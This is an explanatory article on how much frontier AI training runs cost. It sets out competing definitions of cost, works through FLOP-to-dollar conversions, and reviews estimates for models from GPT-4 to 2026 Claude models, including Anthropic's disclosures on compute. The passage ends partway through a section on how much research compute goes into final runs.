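# Forecasts of billion-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar AI training runs and their track record

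## What the cost of a training run can mean

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make the model useful. Specialised chips run text through the model, the model predicts what comes next, and software adjusts every parameter so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The chips repeat this over trillions of words. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, from the start of pretraining (the long stage of learning to predict text) to the finished parameters. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips or more, often for months.

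Since 2018, company leaders, analysts and forecasters have named dates by which a single training run would cost $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. These forecasts are hard to check because people use "the cost of training a model" in at least four senses, and the highest resulting figure for a model can be twenty times the lowest.

The size of a run is easier to pin down than its price. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and for most language models a short formula comes close:

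FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the software calculates the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on some 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, roughly seventy times as many. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to perform the computation used to train GPT-4.

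Developers paid for bigger runs because bigger runs had kept producing better models. In early 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, published "scaling laws" for language, showing that performance improved along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computation grew. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei compared the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if one of them runs out. They therefore have to grow together, which is expensive because ten times the parameters and ten times the text require a hundred times the FLOP.

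Amodei guessed that this works because language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a somewhat larger one writes sentences that make sense, and a still larger one can write paragraphs. He called this explanation speculation and said that only induction from the past ten years supported expecting the next two to look the same.

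### Four costs of one model

The fullest public attempt to price these runs comes from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked through 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by computation when they came out. They preferred the *amortised cost*: the share of the hardware's purchase price that a run uses up, plus the electricity. Chips still work when a run ends, but they have lost value, because better ones have reached the market. Cottier and colleagues set that loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, which leads to this approximation for the hardware:

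amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten. For GPT-4 they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the amortised cost, including electricity, was $40 million. The second figure can be roughly reconstructed from the first by assuming that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chip, that the run began almost two years after the chip went on sale, and that it lasted three months. By the start of the run, the hardware would have been worth about $450 million. A year of use would reduce that value by about $145 million and three months by about $36 million, before adding the cost of electricity.

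*Rental cost* is a simpler measure, the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly market price of renting a chip. That price already includes electricity, networking and the chip owner's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gives figures about twice as high on average, which would put GPT-4 at around $80 million. They consider it an overestimate for the big developers, who own their chips or negotiate private rates.

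The few cases with known costs don't show which method is better. Going by the engineers' logbook, Meta's 2022 model OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, which is closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. BLOOM, an open model from a research consortium, cost about $1.2 million going by the project's accounts, which is between its two estimates and closer to the amortised one.

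*Development cost* also includes the experiments, failed attempts, data and staff that go into a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, which produces the released model, with a median of 2.2. On this basis they put the amortised hardware cost of the whole GPT-4 project at $90 million. Across the four models they studied, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost and research staff, including their equity, 29–49%. The hardware percentages imply that GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop, excluding the cost of acquiring data.

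The best-known figure is the "more than" $100 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for GPT-4. Altman did not define what it covered, and Fortune (2024) called it vague. It probably refers to development cost, since it is more consistent with an estimate of that cost than with $40 million for the final run.

The fourth sense is *cluster capital cost*, the up-front price of the chips, buildings and power equipment that a company will use for many runs. The $800 million figure for GPT-4 is a cost of this kind, though it covers only servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for judging whether a model pays for itself, and the purchase price for judging who can afford to compete.

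All these estimates are uncertain. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, the 90% range for amortised cost is 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The range for the purchase price of its cluster is half to double the central figure, or $400 million to $1.6 billion. These ranges do not overlap, so the gap between the cost of a run and the price of its cluster is much too large to result from errors in the data.

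A company's yearly spending on compute is yet another quantity. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That money paid for serving customers and research as well as final training runs, so dividing it by the number of models released would not give the cost of any of them.

### From FLOP to dollars

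Many forecasts give the size of a future run in FLOP and leave the price to the reader. The conversion is:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

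Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a reference, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format usual in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. At the same price, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about seven months. That is enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 34 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, training GPT-4 would cost about $30 million.

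Two dollars an hour is a fair middle value for renting an H100, but prices change. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Short-term prices vary much more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour, with most single-chip offers between $2 and $7.

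The rise in contract prices also changes the ratio of rental cost to amortised cost. SemiAnalysis knew of customers who had renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they signed two or three years earlier. Under the depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assumed, those chips should have lost roughly half their value or more. When chips hold their value in a shortage, a run costs their owner less in depreciation, while a tenant pays more for the same hours. The gap between the two measures therefore widens, and a 2024 rule of thumb that rental cost is double amortised cost may understate it.

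Newer chips do more work per hour, though not always more per dollar. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format, so it offers more computing per dollar than an H100 rented at $2 an hour only if it rents for less than about $4.50. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $5.45 in November 2026 for chips released since 2024. That group includes other makes and a consumer card as well as the B200, and large developers do not pay posted prices, so the figure is at best an upper guide to what they pay for a B200. In November 2025, the B200's extra speed added little to the rental price. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), the premium for a B200 over an H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, shrank to $0.28 an hour that month before widening to $1.80 the following spring. Developers can also train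 in 8-bit formats, which double the peak speed on these chips, if the lower precision does not harm the model too much.

| Chip and hourly price | Utilisation | FLOP for $1 billion | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 40% | 7.1 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| H100 at $1.70 | 40% | 8.4 × 10^26 | $120 million |
| H100 at $2.35 | 40% | 6.1 × 10^26 | $165 million |
| H100 at $2.00 | 20% | 3.6 × 10^26 | $280 million |
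| B200 at $5.45 | 40% | 5.9 × 10^26 | $170 million |

The row at 20% utilisation matters more than it used to because developers now follow pretraining with long stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Pretraining keeps chips fairly busy (the BLOOM team reported 48% utilisation), but writing an answer one token at a time leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for memory, which raises the cost of every FLOP. The 20% is only an illustration, but two runs with the same FLOP count can plausibly differ twofold in cost for this reason alone. An estimate that treats a modern run as if it were all pretraining will be too low.

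### From a cluster to a run

Other forecasts start from the cost of a data centre. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein in which 3–4% of the budget is $1–1.2 billion, which implies a similar total of very roughly $30–35 billion.

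Spread over five years, the site's $38 billion upfront cost comes to $7.6 billion a year, or $8.5 billion with operating costs. A training run that uses the entire site for three months costs a quarter of that, about $2.1 billion.

Epoch AI also reaches $8.5 billion a year, using a more careful calculation that gives the buildings a longer life than the servers and adds a return on the capital invested in both. The estimate depends most on the assumption that the computing equipment lasts five years. If it lasts three, the annual figure rises to $13 billion and the three-month run to more than $3 billion. If it lasts seven, the run comes to about $1.75 billion. The site is hypothetical, with average American prices, power from the grid, and one type of Nvidia server.

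A three-month run costs about one eighteenth as much as the cluster it runs on. Cottier and colleagues found a ratio of one twentieth for GPT-4, using a different method and older chips. A six-month run would cost about a ninth of the cluster's price, and a three-month run on half the cluster would cost about a thirty-sixth.

The same site can be priced a third way. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 480,000 per gigawatt. At 40% utilisation, those 480,000 chips would perform nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, about 180 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The owner would pay about $55 million for each 10^26 FLOP, compared with $140 million in the H100 example. At Sarı's median posted price for recent chips, a tenant would pay $5.7 billion for the run. The same run on the same chips could therefore be reported as costing $2 billion, $6 billion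 or $38 billion.

Larger sums follow by multiplication. A three-month run costing $1 billion needs a data centre of a little under half a gigawatt, which costs about $18 billion to build. A $100 billion, 2.6-gigawatt cluster supports a three-month run costing about $5.6 billion. For a three-month run to cost $100 billion, a company would need 47 gigawatts, and construction would cost around $1.8 trillion. Spreading that run over a year would still require nearly 12 gigawatts and about $450 billion in construction.

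### Cluster prices in the headlines

Press coverage has often skipped this conversion. In mid-2024 Amodei said on a podcast that training a model might cost $10 billion or $100 billion sometime between 2025 and 2027, without specifying which cost he meant. Tom's Hardware reported this in *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, with "$100 billion models coming" in the headline. Its writer, Jowi Morales, judged the forecast to be on track, but his evidence was all about purchases: a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, Elon Musk's wish to buy 300,000 of them, and a $100 billion data centre that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning.

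Those 300,000 chips would cost $9–12 billion. A three-month run on all of them would use up a twentieth of their five-year life, or $450–600 million of that cost, not counting servers and power. At 2026 building costs, the data centre would support the $5.6 billion run calculated above. Neither purchase was evidence that a $100 billion run was coming. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* covered the same podcast and likewise treated the sum as the price of one model. It gave the date as "the next decade" in one place and 2027 at the latest in another.

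Later that year, two outlets interpreted one of Amodei's answers to Fridman differently. Amodei had begun with the scale of models then in training and ended with hundred-billion-dollar clusters. The trade publication DCD reported that $100 billion data centres were on the horizon. The Marketing AI Institute kept the word "clusters" for the 2027 figure, but took his figure for 2026, above $10 billion, as the cost of training a single model. If Amodei was talking about clusters throughout, a three-month training run on the 2026 cluster would cost about $560 million.

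The speaker shares the blame with journalists, because he changed units in the middle of his answer. Researchers have also had to guess which kind of cost was meant. When Amodei said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year, Cottier and colleagues took him to mean an amortised cost.

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, run costs take about three years and four months to make up an eighteenfold difference. If a forecaster predicts a $10 billion cluster for 2026 and a newspaper reports it as a $10 billion run, the forecast will therefore look more than three years too early even if the cluster opens on time.

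People still quote training costs without saying what they cover. In August 2026 Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, said that training one frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*). That would pay for four to seven months' use of an entire one-gigawatt site if it is an amortised cost, but would buy roughly a tenth of such a site if it is the price of a cluster.

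## Outside estimates of what the largest runs have cost

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so most figures for recent models come from outsiders, who infer them from chip counts, satellite images, benchmark scores and executives' remarks. The best-documented estimate for a very large run is Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

### Grok 4, step by step

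Epoch AI first estimated the chip time used to train Grok 4. It combined some details xAI had given of the resources behind Grok 3, the previous model, with assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up training since. The estimate was 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days.

They then priced those hours in two ways. For the rental cost, they assumed a market price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, which gave a median of $490 million. For the amortised cost, they used the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long the chips would hold their value, assigned Grok 4 a share of the chips' cost based on how much of that period its training took up, and added the cost of electricity.

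An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The researchers doubled this to allow for switches and other equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and multiplied by three quarters, because chips in training average about that fraction of their peak draw. For 246 million chip-hours, this comes to roughly 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, so hardware makes up about nine tenths of the amortised cost, which again totalled $490 million.

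Both totals start from the same 246 million hours, so they would still match if that figure were wrong. The match shows only that owning an H100 and renting one cost about the same per hour under these assumptions. For earlier models, rental estimates had averaged about twice the amortised ones.

Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the number of hours is very uncertain, but it gives no range for the hours. The range of rental prices alone would put the cost between $470 million and $540 million, which is surely too narrow. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put Grok 4 between $370 million and $740 million before counting any error in the hours. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of AI models, allows a threefold error in either direction even for entries with the best reliability grade. If the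 hours for Grok 4 were off by that much, the run could have cost as little as $160 million or as much as $1.5 billion.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the same run's carbon emissions at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000. The gap could come from a different count of chip-hours, or only from different assumptions about how much power the run used and what fuel generated it.

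### The record since GPT-4

The table below lists the largest runs from GPT-4 onwards. Its FLOP figures come from a 2025 list by Epoch AI, except the Grok 4 figure, which is calculated from the 246 million hours at 40% utilisation. The costs up to Grok 2 come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. They appear to be rental costs, since the $79 million for GPT-4 is about twice its amortised cost of $40 million.

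| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $170 million |
| Grok 2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $107 million |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | no figure |
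| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | slightly below Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | $490 million |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra replaced GPT-4 as the most expensive training run by rental cost, at an estimated $192 million. That figure probably overstates what Google spent, because the company trains on chips it designs and pays no market rent for them. Gemini held the record for more than a year, until Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both passed it in the same month. Grok 3 was also the first model in the database with an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

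Whether Grok 4 cost more than Grok 3 is less clear. At $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, the conversion used earlier for a rented H100, Grok 3 would have cost about $640 million. xAI would have needed more than 50% utilisation for Grok 4's 246 million hours to yield even as many FLOP as Epoch AI's list gives for Grok 3. xAI may have managed that, or trained partly in 8-bit formats. Otherwise, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

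The dollar column also mixes prices from different years. According to Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, Epoch AI put Grok 4 at nine times the cost of Meta's Llama 3, which implies about $54 million for Llama 3. The AI Index lists $170 million for the largest version of Llama 3. Training that version would take about 27 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so $54 million works out to $2 an hour and $170 million to more than $6. Comparing the $170 million with the $490 million suggests that costs nearly tripled in a year, although the number of chip-hours grew ninefold.

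Grok 4 may still be the most expensive training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record over time from Epoch AI's database, using amortised costs in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is consistent with the estimate for Grok 4, since $490 million is twelve times GPT-4's $40 million before any adjustment for inflation. Epoch AI updated the database on 24 November 2026, but the recent studies listed on its *AI scaling* page cover data centres, chip sales and company spending, and none gives a cost for a newer run.

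The largest runs often did not produce the best models of their time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Researchers have estimated GPT-4.5's size by two unrelated methods. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, along with a third party's estimate, to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives 185 million H100-hours and about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between roughly $200 million and $750 million.

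At 40% utilisation, 185 million hours would yield 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table lists a quarter of that because Epoch AI estimated its figure from the model's test scores. Its researchers plotted models' scores against their known training compute, fitted a curve for each test, and used the curves to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its scores. When they checked the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6. The score-based figure would lower the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 to about $90 million. The hardware estimate deserves more weight because it uses evidence about the cluster itself, whereas a big model can score badly for its size.

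Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind all the models OpenAI released over about a year, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total, which sets a rough upper limit on the cost of any one of them. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, in a footnote to an article whose main text uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining as an illustration.

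GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of making each generation about a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. That would have cost about $1.4 billion on rented H100s. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Its explanation is that from about September 2024 developers had new ways to train a model to reason after pretraining, and could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of this later training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining alone. Applying the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken experiments and data that OpenAI did not have, and it was under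 pressure from competitors to release something.

A small model can still be expensive to train. One online commentator imagined a GPT-5 with about 250 billion active parameters, trained on ten times as much text as would be efficient for its size. Developers train small models this way because they are cheaper to run. Pretraining would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 175 million H100-hours in an 8-bit format. If OpenAI then used as many hours again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 350 million H100-hours, costing $700 million to $1 billion. But the model would need some 300 trillion tokens of text, which the commentator called unlikely.

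Both accounts describe GPT-5 as fairly small, but they differ on how long OpenAI trained it, which nobody outside the company knows.

### Guesses about the models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. No research group appears to have published a dollar estimate for GPT-6 since then, or for xAI's Grok 5, Google's Gemini 4, or Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The existing estimates are guesses by individuals, some of them quite elaborate.

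Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, bases his estimate on electrical power. He guessed that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing for its own use at the end of 2025 and could give about 300 megawatts of it to pretraining its largest model. That is enough to power 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. The H100s would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format. Nesov supposed that Claude Mythos 5 was a model of this size.

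Nesov did not give a cost for the run, but one can be calculated from his inputs. Three months on 200,000 H100s is 438 million H100-hours, or about $880 million at $2 an hour. He assumes elsewhere that a gigawatt of Trainium 2 rents for about $9.5 billion a year, and at that rate the run would cost about $710 million. Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning or any other training after pretraining.

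Nesov also checked the guess against Anthropic's prices. A run of that size would suit a model with about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active for each token. He compared the estimated cost of serving such a model on recent Nvidia chips with Anthropic's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The resulting gross margin was 88–89%, consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic earns more than 85% on sales of this kind. But a smaller model would cost less to serve and have an even higher margin, so the claim is also consistent with a Mythos half that size.

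Nesov also guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 came from a pretraining run on about 50,000 H100s, a quarter of his figure for Mythos. A run of that size implies roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that outsiders overestimate its training compute and that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nesov accepted the next day, in a reply to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that threshold, and possibly Opus 5 too. If so, his guess for Opus 4.8 was at least three times too high.

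He correctly pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to be larger, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, but the figure for Mythos came from the same kind of reasoning. Nesov estimated how many chips a company could have used and assumed that it used them for a full three months. A company that prefers to use its chips for experiments or customers will train a smaller model than this method predicts.

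### What outsiders cannot see

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without parameter and token counts, researchers cannot use the usual formula for FLOP, so they estimate it from the hardware, which requires knowing the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI notes that developers often say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

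Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, because the researchers had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration. That grade allows an estimate to be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. The bound is very loose, but "ten times GPT-4" still compares one rough number with another.

When even the hardware is unknown, training compute can still be estimated from test scores, but the newest models are the hardest to estimate this way. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which do better on tests by computing for longer before they answer, so a high score no longer implies a large training run. Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models. Improvements in training methods also always bias the estimates upward, because a newer model gets more out of each FLOP and a curve fitted to older models therefore overestimates the newer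 model's training compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to convert FLOP to dollars. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP on rented H100s costs about $560 million, four times the usual figure. An outsider who knew the exact FLOP count of a 2026 model would still have to guess how the developer had divided it between the two stages. There is also no settled rule for what belongs in the count. Epoch AI asks whether the cost of training a large model should be included in the cost of a smaller model trained on text the large one generated.

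Many models have no cost estimate. *Historical Baseline*, a personal project that analyses Epoch AI's data, counted 1,011 notable models, of which 521 had a figure for training compute and 179 had a cost. The record is therefore the highest cost that someone has been able to estimate, and the same database could include a more expensive run with no cost listed.

The database does not include models that companies never announce. Denain and Wu list unreleased models among the things AI companies use research compute for. Outsiders sometimes learn of one because its developer talks about it early, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training. If a company trains a very large model for internal use and says nothing, the only outward sign may be a data centre that draws more power than the company's known products would explain.

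## What companies have disclosed about their training costs

The most specific company statements about recent training costs come from Anthropic, and the sums are small. In early 2025 Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had just written about its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Mollick as saying that Anthropic told him the model had "cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future ones would be much bigger.

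The price and the size are consistent. At the $140 million per 10^26 FLOP worked out earlier for rented H100s, $20–50 million buys 1.4–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4's training used. Anthropic did not say what the cost covered, but it probably meant the computing for the final run.

The cost given for that run may cover only the training that Anthropic added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same score at the end of pretraining in figures that Anthropic published later, so the three may share one pretrained model. The total would still be far below $1 billion with the original pretraining included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

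### Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP

Those scores come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article dated 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November. Pachocki had proposed that companies set common limits on their progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan thought that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, and that total training compute was a worse guide to a model's abilities than loss. In arguing this, he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them with considerably less.

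机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the disclosure covers some of the models that set new capability records. It also covers post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and whatever else follows pretraining. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this on X, according to backslashN.

At the H100 rate, most of the year's Claude models therefore cost less than $140 million in chip time, if the chips averaged 40% utilisation. Utilisation is lower during reinforcement learning, and an average of 20% would raise the maximum cost to $280 million. A run within the limit could cost $1 billion only if utilisation averaged less than 6%, for example if half the FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 3% utilisation. Denain and Wu use 1–10% for reinforcement learning in their appendix, which is below the range in their main text, so this case is extreme but not impossible.

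The most likely exceptions are the largest models, Mythos and Fable. Training either one would have had to use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times the limit, to cost $1 billion on the same H100s. Nesov, the LessWrong writer cited above, now uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5. That comes to about $420 million, less than half the cost implied by his earlier guess for Mythos.

Nesov expects the first much larger run to be the one Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, which he estimates at roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It would cost $2.1 billion at the H100 rate, or about $825 million for an owner of newer chips who pays $55 million per 10^26 FLOP, as in the gigawatt example. Even if Nesov is right about the size, whether the run costs more than $1 billion depends on which rate is used.

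The disclosure also leaves out models that Anthropic has not released. Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan identified the November model as the most capable in use inside the company. It has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. A lower loss can come from a larger run or from better methods, so it can't be used to infer the training cost. Nesov guesses that better methods explain most of the gain.

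### How far to trust the figure

Anthropic had a policy reason to publish its numbers, and some motive to stress how small its runs are. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, and saying that record-setting models fall below the current threshold supports that argument. But McCandlish also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the numbers hurt Anthropic competitively. Publishing a false figure would also be risky, because Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff.

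The figure is weak evidence about other companies' training runs. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. If he is right, an OpenAI or Google model of similar ability took more FLOP to train and probably cost more.

Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. At H100 prices, the most advanced models would cost no more than $140 million each to train, unless reinforcement learning took up much of the run. He still called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

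### Anthropic's accounts as an upper bound

A company that rents its chips cannot have spent more on a training run than it spent on all its computing while the run lasted. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so it could not have carried out a billion-dollar run that year. By You's estimate, the company's compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year. At that pace it would have spent about $1.7 billion in 2024, and a billion-dollar run would have taken more than half of that.

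After 2024, total reported compute spending is too large to show whether a company carried out a billion-dollar training run. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expense of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A billion-dollar run would have been 11% of the 2026 figure, and readers could not identify it in a total that also covers serving customers.

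The timing of the largest models tightens the bound somewhat. Kaplan's charts date the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to April 2026, so Anthropic probably did much of the model's pretraining in the second half of 2025. The geometric mean of the compute bills for the half-years on either side gives an estimate of about $4.6 billion for those six months. That is compatible with a December 2025 projection, reported by The Information and cited in Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, of a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of $4.5 billion. Those figures imply costs of about $9.7 billion for the whole year. A billion-dollar run would have used more than a fifth of all Anthropic's computing in that half-year, while the company was also serving a fast-growing number of customers.

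Anthropic spent $9.9 billion between July and September 2026, including $5 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Part of the rise in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computation.

Anthropic has published one breakdown of its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It covers the week of 13–20 July, when safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development. Two summaries disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research, while 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지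 지표 공개 공개* (2026) describes it as safety's share within that AI-led research.

On either reading, the categories describe what the research was for and who led it, but don't separate final runs from experiments. Even if they did, one week would be a poor sample, since a company may use a large part of its chips for a final run for three months and then have no final run for the next three. Anthropic proposes that companies publish their category definitions and let outsiders rerun the classification on a random sample. The same procedure would work for final runs if a company added them as a category.

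### How much research compute goes into final runs

The best evidence on that share comes from Denain and Wu, who studied OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending.

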